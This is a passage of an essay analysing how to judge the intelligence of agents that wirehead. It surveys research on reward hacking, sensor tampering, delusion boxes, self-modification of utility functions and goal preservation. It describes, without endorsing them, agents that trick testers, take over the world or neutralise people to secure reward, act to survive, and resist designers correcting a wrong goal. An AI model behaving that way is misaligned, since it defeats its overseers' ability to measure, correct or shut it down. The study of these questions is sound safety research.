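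We can infer much less from a single press of the off switch. The robot may have been avoiding penalties, saving electricity or trying to stop existing, or it may have had a faulty wire. All of these explanations fit what we saw, and the robot will do nothing further to help us choose between them. We would have to rely on its record or on tests of an identical robot.

The main weakness of this account is that the answer can differ between observers. An engineer who can trace every step of a robot's program may have no use for its goals, while the office manager relies on them every day. McCarthy's definition then has a clear answer for the manager but not for the engineer. This makes it less exact, and exactness is one of Carnap's four criteria. The problem matters less for complicated systems, where even the engineer will often find it quicker to reason from the goal.

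### Punishment and negative intelligence

A more formal test would not need an observer. Part of it could come from Alexander and Hutter, who study a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that also allows punishments, with rewards from −1 to 1. They define an agent as ignoring rewards if its choices would have the same probabilities whatever rewards it had received. We could therefore change only the rewards in an agent's history and check whether its behaviour stays the same, as the stone's would.

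We can work out such an agent's score by pairing every agent with a mirror image, which behaves as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. Environments also have mirror images, in which every reward changes its sign. Alexander and Hutter prove that the mirror-image agent in the mirror-image environment has the same expected total reward as the original agent in the original environment, but with the opposite sign. They then construct a programming language in which every environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image. Each program starts with either the keyword POS, which leaves the rewards as they are, or NEG, which flips their signs.

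On this measure, an agent and its mirror image have opposite scores. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so it scores 0. Any lucky win in one environment is cancelled by an equal loss in the flipped version. The stone and Minsky's box therefore score 0. So does an agent that immediately switches itself off in every environment, if we count nothing after the shutdown. A score of 0 is the middle of this scale, whereas it was the worst possible score in the toy example.

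Agents that seek punishment fall in the lower half of the scale. One that earned −0.6 in each of the three toy environments would have a negative intelligence score of −0.525. Alexander and Hutter defend this because the score measures performance, and such an agent performs worse than one that pays no attention. But they also consider ignoring the minus sign. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know the answers as well as someone who gets them all right, and we might assume that the mistakes were deliberate. They don't choose between the signed score, which measures performance, and the unsigned score, which measures the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme.

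Dropping the minus sign is a small step towards counting the agent's own goals, and Alexander and Hutter note that it fits better with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. An agent that rigged its own signal to deliver constant punishment would score low on the first measure but could score high on the second. The step is small because the second measure still covers only two goals, more reward and less. A brilliant robot that cared about the messes on the floor and ignored its rewards would score 0 on both measures, like the stone.

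Sensitivity to reward is therefore too narrow a test for goals. A better test would change what the agent's actions bring about and check whether the agent adjusts. If we move the mess, the brilliant robot will follow it, and if we block the door, it will look for another way in, while the stone will do neither. This is close to Ryle's test of the marksman, which moves the target, and it would let us credit an agent with goals that nobody rewards. We would still have to decide how many such changes to try and how large a response to require.

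### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's formula uses a fixed language, which they call the reference machine. Changing the reference machine often matters little when we measure complexity, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, and no complexity rises by more than the translator's length. But ten extra bits of complexity reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and this can change which agent scores higher.

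Leike and Hutter give an extreme example, an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. We can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it gets the first action right and below 0.001 if it gets it wrong, whatever it does later. If we arrange for AIXI's first action to be the wrong one, AIXI scores near the bottom, even though it is supposed to be the perfect agent.

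The same trick can give a useless agent a high intelligence score. For any policy that a computer can follow, we can give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter prove that the policy's score can then come as close as we like to the highest available. Their example is the policy "do nothing". If we treat a robot that is switched off as one that does nothing, some reference machine would rank it among the most intelligent agents.

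Nobody would choose these machines in practice, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter expect that switching between simple reference machines would make only a minor difference to highly intelligent agents. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Requiring that programs translate easily to and from a standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. Alexander and Hutter propose symmetry between rewards and punishments as one requirement, which narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. They also suggest that dependence on the reference machine could be useful, since someone measuring chess intelligence could pick a machine on which chess environments have short programs.

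A much milder change of reference machine can reverse a verdict about wireheading. Suppose a talented robot earns 0.9 in the guessing game and the maze but puts tape on its sensor in the office, and we count only the intended task. It scores 0.9 × (1/2 + 1/8) = 0.5625, which beats the honest worker's 0.525. If we switch to a reference machine that gives the office the 1-bit program and the guessing game the 2-bit one, the worker still scores 0.525, but the talented robot drops to 0.9 × (1/4 + 1/8) = 0.3375. Whether its skill elsewhere makes up for the dirty office depends on the office's weight, which the definition alone does not fix. If two robots are equally good at everything else, as in the table, then on every reference machine the wireheader scores higher if we count reward and lower if we count the state of the floor.

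## Wireheading and the goal that reward stands for

To judge a wireheader by its own goal, we need to know what it believes and whether it cares about the signal or about what the signal stands for. A cleaning robot that tapes over its sensor has made a mistake if it believes the tape cleans the floor, but it may not have if it knows the floor is still dirty.

### Four acts

People use the word "wireheading" loosely for at least four acts, which our cleaning robot could carry out as follows.

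| Act | What the robot does | What it interferes with |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a badly specified reward | Locks the office so that nobody can come in and spill anything | Nothing, since the sensor and the count stay accurate |
| Falsifying its own sensors | Puts tape over the dirt sensor | What the sensor detects |
| Seizing the reward channel | Edits the memory cell that holds its score | The score, whatever the sensor detects |
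| Rewriting its own utility function | Changes its goal so that every outcome counts as perfect | The standard by which it judges outcomes |

Only the tape and the edited score are wireheading in the strict sense. Locking the office is a different kind of reward hacking, since the designers forgot to mention that people need to work there. Ring and Orseau give a similar example. To get a robot to explore, its designers reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and it soon learns to do both by driving in circles.

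Rewriting the utility function changes the agent itself rather than the information or reward that reaches it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) therefore treat it as a separate problem from wireheading.

### Where the boundary blurs

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. He thinks it clearly wireheads if it seizes the reward channel by rewriting its internal reward counter, changing the wire that feeds the counter, or threatening the people who decide what goes down the wire. It also wireheads if it falsifies its sensors by taking over the world's barometers and making them record high pressure. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really does rise, though not in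 a way that anyone wanted, and Armstrong doesn't think this is a clear case of wireheading.

Another of Armstrong's cases is harder to classify. The AI builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air. Armstrong calls this wireheading too, although every barometer works and correctly reports the pressure of the air around it. But if the domes grew until they merged into one around the planet, an AI that pumped air into it would have raised the air pressure just as its designers asked. At some point as the domes grow, the AI stops wireheading, but no particular size marks that point.

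Armstrong says an agent wireheads if it neglects the goal and manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that then no longer measures the goal. Small domes, unlike a planetary dome, are narrow compared with the atmosphere, but how narrow a channel must be is a matter of judgment. One agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Armstrong doubts that this is wireheading, because hitting targets is a large part of the game. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an agent found a way to score by going in circles in SimCity, where the score reflects how well the player runs a whole city.

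A commenter on the post doubts that the half-grown domes matter much, because a simple goal might lead an AI to build small domes or a huge one, but no reasonably simple goal would lead it to stop in between.

Armstrong raises a more serious problem in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019). In the example, a tester presses a button whenever an AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends only on the button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it. If the developers wanted an honest assessment, the AI has wireheaded. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers just want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the same software has done its job by behaving in the same way.

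Whether an act counts as wireheading thus depends partly on what somebody else wanted, so to judge whether the agent acted intelligently, we have to look at what the agent itself values rather than rely on the label alone.

### The delusion box

The four agents of the Simpleton Gambit differ in just this respect. Ring and Orseau imagine giving them a "delusion box", which sits between an agent and the rest of the world and can change whatever the agent observes. At each step, the agent acts on the world and chooses a program for the box. The world sends back an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The initial program passes observations on unchanged. The rest of the world can't read the program, so nobody can punish the agent for choosing a different one.

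The agents have to discover the box by exploring. Let p be the probability that an agent gives to the box's existence.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it can program the box to replace this number with a constant 1. Hibbard points out that this closely matches the original experiment by Olds and Milner, in which the rat's own action raised its reward.

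To find out when the agent will do this, let r be its average reward if it leaves the box alone in a world that has one. If it uses the box, it gets 1 per step, provided that the box exists. Ring and Orseau make the worst assumption about the case where there is no box and count it as zero, so using the box is worth at least p. If the agent doesn't try to use the box, it gets r in a world with a box. For a world without one, they make the best assumption, which is a reward of 1. Not using the box is therefore worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1. The agent will certainly use the box once

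p > p × r + 1 − p

Collecting the terms with p on the left gives p × (2 − r) > 1, and so

p > 1/(2 − r)

If the agent averages 0.5 by doing its task, the threshold is 1/1.5, so it will use the box by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists. If it averages 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91%. An agent that is good at its task has less to gain from the box and needs to be surer. But the threshold is below 1 for any agent whose average is below 1. Hibbard (2012) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that exploration can bring p as close to 1 as we like, so a reward-seeker that keeps exploring will end up using the box.

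The assumptions behind this threshold favour honest work. If the agent instead averages r whether or not the box exists, and gets nothing when it tries to use a box that isn't there, then using the box has the higher expected reward whenever p is greater than r. An agent that averages 0.5 would then use the box once p exceeds 50%, rather than 67%.

The goal-seeking agent, whose goal halves in value with each step of delay, judges success purely by its observations. A robot of this kind might aim to receive the images that a camera would record in a spotless office. It could clean the office or have the box show it the images. If cleaning takes 10 steps, it is worth 2^(−10). If the box can show the images in 3 steps, using it is worth at least p × 2^(−3), so the box is the better choice if p is greater than 2^(−7), which is less than 1%.

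The real world is complicated and will sometimes surprise the prediction-seeking agent, but a box that displays an endless row of zeros never will. So once the agent thinks the box probably exists, it has the box show it something predictable.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains most from observations it could not have predicted, since these rule out the most theories. It already knows whatever it tells the box to display, so using the box this way would teach it almost nothing about the world. The agent might experiment with the box to find out how it works, but Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently.

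The other three agents seek observations with some feature, such as a high reward or a predictable pattern, and the box can produce any such feature. The knowledge-seeker aims to learn about the world from its observations, which it can't do once the box replaces them.

Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than full proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker applies to an ideal version that plans with full knowledge of how the environment works, and they expect a version that has to learn this to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. Although it would leave its sensor uncovered, it would make a poor cleaning robot because it would clean only when cleaning taught it something. Hibbard likewise objects that its utility function is very specialised, whereas designers want to prevent self-delusion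 in agents with many different goals.

The reward-seeker can still see the world when it uses the box, because it only has to overwrite its reward. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see the world.

### An agent with something to lose

So far, the agents could use the box without risk because nothing could harm them. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's program inside the world, where the environment can read and alter it. They analyse a simple case in which the program is always either the original or a "simpleton" like the one in the Simpleton Gambit, which makes the box report a reward of 0.

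"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares the best possible reward-seeker with a survival agent, which gets 1 at each step if its original program is intact and 0 if it isn't. While the reward-seeker's program is intact, it has the delusion box report a reward of 1. If something replaces the program with the simpleton, the reward falls to 0, so the reward-seeker gets the same rewards as the survival agent. Both plan over the same number of steps, so the same behaviour is best for both, and the reward-seeker acts as if its only goal were to survive.

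This gives a wireheading reward-seeker a strong reason not to switch itself off. If it plans 1,000 steps ahead and averages a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work, it gives up 500 by switching off immediately, but with the box it gives up 1,000. The same reasoning doesn't apply to our cleaning robots, which can only lose points.

Staying alive can require a lot of intelligence. In the simple case, the reward-seeker still receives accurate information about the world, so it can watch for threats. A goal-seeker might first have to find a safe place to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker is worse off because it has to look at the world to protect itself, and doing so leads to the prediction errors it tries to avoid.

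A survival agent can also become too cautious. Suppose an action deletes its program for one step, and the environment then restores it. Once the agent assigns a high enough probability to the deletion, it will never take that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

The proof of equivalence covers only the simple case and an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think the result has a more general meaning, and that real reward-seekers with access to a delusion box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". But the result depends on the simpleton getting no reward.

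### Valuing the state of the world

Hibbard proposes a different kind of agent, whose utility depends on its model of the world. He illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He concludes that they are reasonably happy, which is one of the things he wants. Their happiness matters to him even when he can't observe it, so he doesn't want to replace his view of them with a more cheerful one. If he watches a film, he sees many things that aren't true, but they don't affect what he believes about the dogs.

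An agent with a model-based utility function learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model's state. Hibbard uses a small example to show why such an agent would not choose to fool itself. The environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 for each step at which it correctly guesses the third. The variables follow a regular pattern, except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value.

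The agent can overwrite its observations, but it would then miss these irregularities. Its guesses would gradually become no better than a coin toss, which earns only 0.5 per step on average. It can predict this from its model, so it leaves its observations alone.

Hibbard notes that if the environment were perfectly predictable, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to make observations. It would then have no reason to protect its observations or to fake them. A more practical difficulty is that designers have to specify what matters before the agent has learned its model. If they tell it to seek outcomes in which John Smith is healthy, for example, the agent has to find something in its model that matches John Smith and his health, and it may find no match or pick the wrong person.

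Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches in chess. An agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, but it can also modify its sensors so that they always report 1. An agent that values reward and an agent that values the state of the board calculate the value of an action a as follows:

Reward agent: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

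Utility agent: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

Here s is a state the action may lead to, r is the reward the agent might observe in that state, and P is the probability the agent assigns. The utility u(s) is 1 if the board is won and −1 if it is lost. The observed reward does not appear in the utility agent's formula.

Suppose playing on gives a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, while tampering with the sensors takes so long that the agent loses on time. Playing on is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to either agent. Tampering is worth 1 to the reward agent and −1 to the utility agent. The two agents agree about everything that will happen, including the lost game and the false report, and choose differently only because they value different things.

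Giving an agent a goal about the state of the world does not always prevent wireheading, because the sensor is also part of the world. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that gives the highest value to states in which the sensor always reports 1, so an agent with this function has an incentive to tamper with the sensor. They prove that this incentive disappears if the utility function depends only on the state of the rest of the world.

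### An agent that is unsure of its goal

It can be hard to write down a utility function for a vague goal like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider an agent that doesn't know which utility function is right and treats reward as evidence about it. This agent can cheat by manipulating the evidence.

In one of their examples, the chess agent can either lose or reach a neutral state worth 0. It believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. The expected value of losing is therefore 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent should choose the neutral state. But it could also lose and rig its sensor to report 1. Only the theory that losing is worth +1 fits this report, so the agent would become certain of that theory. It foresees this and scores the plan by what it will believe afterwards, which gives the plan a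 value of 1, so it loses on purpose.

Everitt and Hutter solve this by forbidding actions that would bias the evidence. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. What you see may be evidence that there is milk, but your decision to look should not be. Holding a picture of milk before your eyes breaks the rule. Under the rule, losing is again worth −1/3 and the agent prefers the neutral state.

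They also tested the rule in a simulation with 20 possible states: five situations, each with four versions of the sensor. An ordinary reward agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule limited the other agent to states with an accurate sensor. The test was very small, and the theory covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it is unclear how well the solution would work over a long series of actions.

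### Rewriting the goal

An agent that values the state of the world could still change what it values. Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe a chess agent that enters its moves through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. The agent would then value a lost game as much as a won one.

Whether the agent enters the command depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it expects perfect scores and enters the command. An "ignorant" agent does not account for how changing itself will affect its later choices, so it is indifferent to the command and may enter it by accident. A "realistic" agent predicts that its future self would no longer try to win. It judges that outcome by its current utility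 function and refuses.

Hibbard applies similar reasoning to himself. He avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he now values his health and his relationship with his wife, and he predicts that addiction would stop him valuing them.

A realistic agent may still wirehead. If its current goal is to maximise reward, it will protect that goal, but it may tamper with whatever reports the reward. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out an agent that alters the chess program to give high reward without a win.

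An agent that rewrites its goal can also respond to shutdown differently from one that uses a delusion box. A reward-seeker with the box has to keep running to collect its reward. After a hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function, it may care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, or it may not care whether someone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues describe both outcomes but do not work out when each would occur.

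### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people choosing whether to plug into a machine for life, a choice that resembles wireheading. The machine would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. Nozick expected most people to refuse, which he saw as evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself. Everitt and Hutter remark that a reward agent would enter the machine but a utility agent would not.

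Most people surveyed say they would refuse to enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of 79 students preferred reality. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused ignored part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

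People may also refuse because they prefer to leave things as they are, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine they were already in a machine and could leave. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% chose to stay if their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if they would be a millionaire in Monaco. The samples were small, and only 24 people answered the prison question. But if contact with reality were all that mattered to people, we would expect far more to leave.

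Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. A small majority, 55%, said the stranger should choose the machine, but he had been much happier there. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people recommended reality.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Rowland's study badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. The flaw is real, but it probably didn't change the result much, because when Rowland asked the 73 people to explain their choice, only one said that it made no difference. The most likely interpretation of all these surveys is that many people value both pleasure and contact with reality, and will give up some of one for enough of the other.

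When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasure without affecting perception of the world, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The encyclopedia treats this as a different thought experiment, because someone who takes the pill doesn't lose touch with reality. The pill is like the reward-seeker's delusion box, which changes only the reward, while the machine is like the goal-seeker's, which replaces the whole view. People seem to object more to losing touch with reality than to unearned pleasure, though a pill is also more familiar than a tank with electrodes.

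These surveys asked which life people would choose or recommend, not whether choosing the machine is stupid. Someone who values only pleasure and believes the machine works can plug in without making any mistake.

### Which wireheaders are deceived?

People who enter Nozick's machine know what they are choosing, but in his 1989 version of the story they then forget that they have plugged in, so they believe that they really wrote the novel.

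Despite its name, the delusion box does not delude the reward-seeker, which still sees the rest of the world and knows that its reward comes from its own program. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker can no longer see the world, but their record of past actions includes the program they gave the box. They lack information about the outside world but need not believe anything false about it.

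We could test whether the robot with the tape is deceived by offering it a large extra reward, through a channel it can't tamper with, for telling us correctly whether the floor is clean. If it remembers the tape and knows how often people spill coffee, it will say the floor is dirty. If it says the floor is clean, the tape has probably fooled it.

Some agents fail by their own standards because they misunderstand what they are doing. A robot that values a clean floor might cover its sensor because it thinks this removes the dirt. The ignorant chess agent might erase its own goal with a command whose effects it did not foresee. As with the pistol mistaken for a hair dryer, such a mistake counts against an agent's intelligence only if the agent could have known better.

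The agent that loses at chess in order to change its own beliefs is harder to judge. It deliberately makes itself certain of something false. Its calculation is correct and rather clever. But if its goal is to find out what its designers want and do it, the plan fails, like a detective who closes a case by planting evidence. Whether the act was intelligent depends on whether we take the agent's goal to be the formula it maximises or its designers' purpose in writing that formula.

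The reward-seeker does not mistake a false reading for a clean floor. It can know that the floor is dirty and that its designers wanted it clean, and it can predict the results of its actions as well as the utility agent does. If we judge it by its own goal, using the box is intelligent, though a critic can still say that reward is a foolish thing to want. Using the box does not show that the reward-seeker is more intelligent than the utility agent, which could discover the same trick but would have no use for it.

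## The argument that a highly intelligent agent would wirehead

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach suggested in 2018 that a sufficiently intelligent agent would wirehead, although an agent can apparently be very intelligent without doing so. According to his "Lebowski theorem", no superintelligent AI (one far more intelligent than any human) will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function".

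The Lebowski theorem is named after the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero avoids work and goes bowling. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* calls it a "tongue-in-cheek tweet" and treats it as a reply to Bostrom, who imagined an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and starts turning the Earth into paperclip factories. On this reading, the AI would see how much work that is and make itself stop caring about paperclips.

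The post also quotes an older version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. In the novel, a dim machine does whatever it is told, while a smart one first considers whether it would be easier to get out of the job. Some computers, called "mimicretins", pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone, and a tester who judged them by their work would badly underrate their intelligence.

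### From joke to argument

Nobody has proved the theorem, but we can turn it into an argument:

1. The agent's final goal is to get reward.
2. The agent can find a way to seize its reward.
3. Seizing the reward is easier than doing the task.
4. The agent will therefore seize the reward.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the agent takes the easiest route to its goal. "Hacking" can also mean two things. A robot that edits the memory cell holding its score keeps the same goal, whereas the paperclip AI changes its goal when it makes itself stop caring. The argument above does not cover the second kind of hacking, and an agent might be willing to do one kind and not the other.

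### Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

AIXI's goal is reward by definition, but engineers usually have to train real systems. In reinforcement learning, they adjust a system after each reward so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this training need not produce an agent whose goal is reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever our cleaning robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever made the robot notice the rubbish and carry it to the bin. It would strengthen a desire for button presses only if such a desire had helped produce the behaviour. The robot may later work out what the button does, and that pressing it would strengthen its own desire to press buttons. If the robot wants the rubbish gone, this is a reason to leave the button alone. Turner admits that a robot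 that hit the button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and so recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences of pressing it.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes without making this most people's main goal. If every bin in training were red, a robot that wanted reward, one that wanted rubbish in bins and one that wanted to visit red objects might all behave alike, so training could not favour one over the others.

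This answer works only if the different goals lead to the same behaviour, and Turner's critics replied that they often don't. Suppose the dirt sensor can't detect anything under the rug. A robot that wants a clean floor will lift the rug, while a robot that wants reward will spend that time cleaning elsewhere and collect more reward. Training then favours the reward-seeker, but it equally favours a robot that wants a clean floor everywhere except under rugs. Wanting reward has a clear advantage only if training has many different flaws, because that one desire then leads the robot to exploit them all.

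Turner has since withdrawn part of the original argument, which relied on a system developing other goals during training before it learned about reward. Large language models learn what reward is from huge amounts of text before anyone rewards them, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner now gives reward-seeking agents a higher probability than in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce them by itself.

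According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, many recent models work out how their answers will be scored and deliberately aim for a high score. This makes the premise that the agent wants reward harder to dismiss but does not establish it, because a model might want the score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

A later essay, *Two notions of a goal*, distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the metric that measures its success. Feedback can change what an agent aims for while it is learning. After training ends, the agent only chooses actions, whereas people keep learning as they act. A trained robot may receive no reward at all, and then it has no reward signal to seize. But it could have learned to want a high number on a counter, which would give it a reason to tamper with the counter.

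### Seizing the reward may be hard work

High intelligence lends the most support to the premise that the agent can find a way to its reward. Yampolskiy expects that hiding the reward function, much as Lenat did with Eurisko's scoring code, will work for early systems. But a superintelligent system might break the security, get someone else to break it, or pressure its designers.

Wireheading is not necessarily easier than doing the assigned task. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes seizing the reward as "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". But to keep its reward at the maximum for the rest of its life, the agent in that paper's scenario first takes over the world and neutralises everyone who might interfere, which is much harder than a task like cleaning an office.

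A pure maximiser prefers the larger total and is indifferent to effort unless effort reduces that total. Suppose our robot gets a reward of 0.9 per step by cleaning. It could instead fake its score at once and get 1 per step, but the staff would notice after 100 steps and scrap it. Or it could spend 40 steps without reward making sure that nobody can stop it, and then get 1 per step. The last column below subtracts the energy each plan uses: 200 for cleaning, 1 for the quick fake and 300 for taking control.

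| Plan | Reward over 100 steps | Reward over 1,000 steps | Reward over 1,000 steps, minus energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the office | 90 | 900 | 700 |
| Fake the score at once | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Take control, then fake the score | 60 | 960 | 660 |

The quick fake is the easiest plan, and it is the best one for a robot that looks only 100 steps ahead. A robot that looks 1,000 steps ahead does best with the hardest plan if energy use is ignored, and with honest work if it is counted. If nobody ever noticed the quick fake, it would be worth 1,000, or 999 after subtracting the energy used, and the robot that looks 1,000 steps ahead would choose it too.

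The argument should therefore be based on which action brings the most total reward, rather than which is easiest. If seizing the reward brings a higher expected total than anything else, a reward maximiser that knows this will do it. This version is sound, but the machine in it is no longer lazy. Yampolskiy imagines one that turns the matter of the universe into computer memory to store an ever larger reward. That requires a reward with no upper limit, but a machine whose reward had a limit could still work hard to protect it.

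### Why an agent would keep its goal

A different objection applies to the paperclip AI that makes itself stop caring. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because an agent judges a change of goals by its current goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If someone changed it into an agent that wants to burn them, it would go on to do things that are terrible by its original standard.

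Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He calls this "goal-content integrity". The argument does not apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will often revise as it learns. Bostrom suggests that for software, keeping the final goal may matter even more than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running.

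Before making itself stop caring about paperclips, the paperclip AI would predict how many there would be afterwards. There would presumably be far fewer, so it would keep its goal. Dropping the goal would save it a great deal of work, but saving work isn't something it wants.

Omohundro allows that some intelligent agents might wirehead. He imagines a chess machine with a counter in its memory for the games it has won. As with the chess agents that could tamper with their sensors, the outcome depends on what the machine values. If it wants a high count, it can keep adding to the counter, but if it wants to win games, it will try to prevent any change that would make it inflate the count.

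Yampolskiy doubts that this protection would work in practice. He discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi, who does not want anyone killed and so refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. But a real Gandhi might not know what the pill does. An agent that judges changes to itself with 99% accuracy would still get one in a hundred wrong. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, Yampolskiy expects it to go astray as soon as it is turned on.

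This seems too pessimistic. Hardly any of those decisions would be about changing the agent's goal, and an agent that knows it makes mistakes can refuse pills it doesn't understand. Changing its goal by mistake also wouldn't necessarily lead to wireheading, since the new goal could be just as hard to achieve as the old one.

Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understands its own design may realise that its "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, and could then switch to an easier goal. But an agent can recognise that it pursues goals without wanting to fulfil just any goal. A machine that only wants to win at chess gains nothing by fulfilling some other goal. The suggestion does fit an agent that wants high utility regardless of what its utility function measures.

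### Judging the future by present or later goals

That agent is very close to the "hedonistic" chess agent in the work of Everitt and colleagues, which enters a command that makes its utility function always return 1. The "ignorant" agent is indifferent to the command, and the "realistic" agent refuses it. The three calculate the expected value of a plan in different ways:

Hedonistic: V = Σ γ^k × u_later(h_k)

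Ignorant: V = Σ γ^k × u_now(h_k), assuming that it will go on acting as it does now

Realistic: V = Σ γ^k × u_now(h_k), assuming that it will act as its changed self would

Here h_k is the history after k more steps, γ is the discount factor, u_now is the agent's current utility function, and u_later is whichever utility function it will have after those k steps.

Suppose γ is 0.9. A utility of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the agent averages 0.6 per step by playing chess, keeping its goal is worth 6. Suppose that after the change it would play carelessly and average only 0.1 per step by its old standard.

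| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. Since utility never exceeds 1, no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and the hedonistic agent achieves this maximum by changing its utility function immediately.

A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only ever change itself in harmless ways. To prove this, suppose the agent considers handing over to a successor that would act worse, by the original utility function, after some possible observation. The agent predicts this, so it rejects the plan as having a lower expected value than carrying on as before. The successor it does choose will act as well as the original would have, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's choices.

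Hibbard had already proved a similar result for an agent that changes itself only if it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues don't need this condition, so their agent can break ties in any way. But they assume that the agent knows what each change would do to it, so their theorem does not address Yampolskiy's worry about unfamiliar pills.

An ignorant agent that learned to predict the effects of changing itself, and used those predictions, would become realistic and refuse the command. But Everitt and colleagues point out that their result about the hedonistic agent holds even if that agent correctly predicts how its changed self will act. The hedonistic agent has not overlooked anything, so thinking harder would not change its decision.

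Designers would not always want an agent to keep its goal. If they gave a realistic agent the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct the goal. It might even modify itself to stop exploring if exploring lowered its expected utility.

### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Even an agent that judges by its present goals may have reason to change them. Omohundro and Bostrom both mention an agent that deletes part of its utility function because that part uses a lot of memory and will rarely matter. Bostrom adds the case of an agent whose final goals include having certain motives, such as compassion. Both also note that an agent may benefit from changing its goal if others can see the change.

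Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this last case in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They argue that an agent may have reason to change its goal, and not just its behavior, because other people may respond to the goal itself. In their example, a villain with a gun and a "neuroscanner" that can read utility functions threatens to shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it changes its utility function. The scanner would detect pretense, so the agent may serve its goal best by giving it up.

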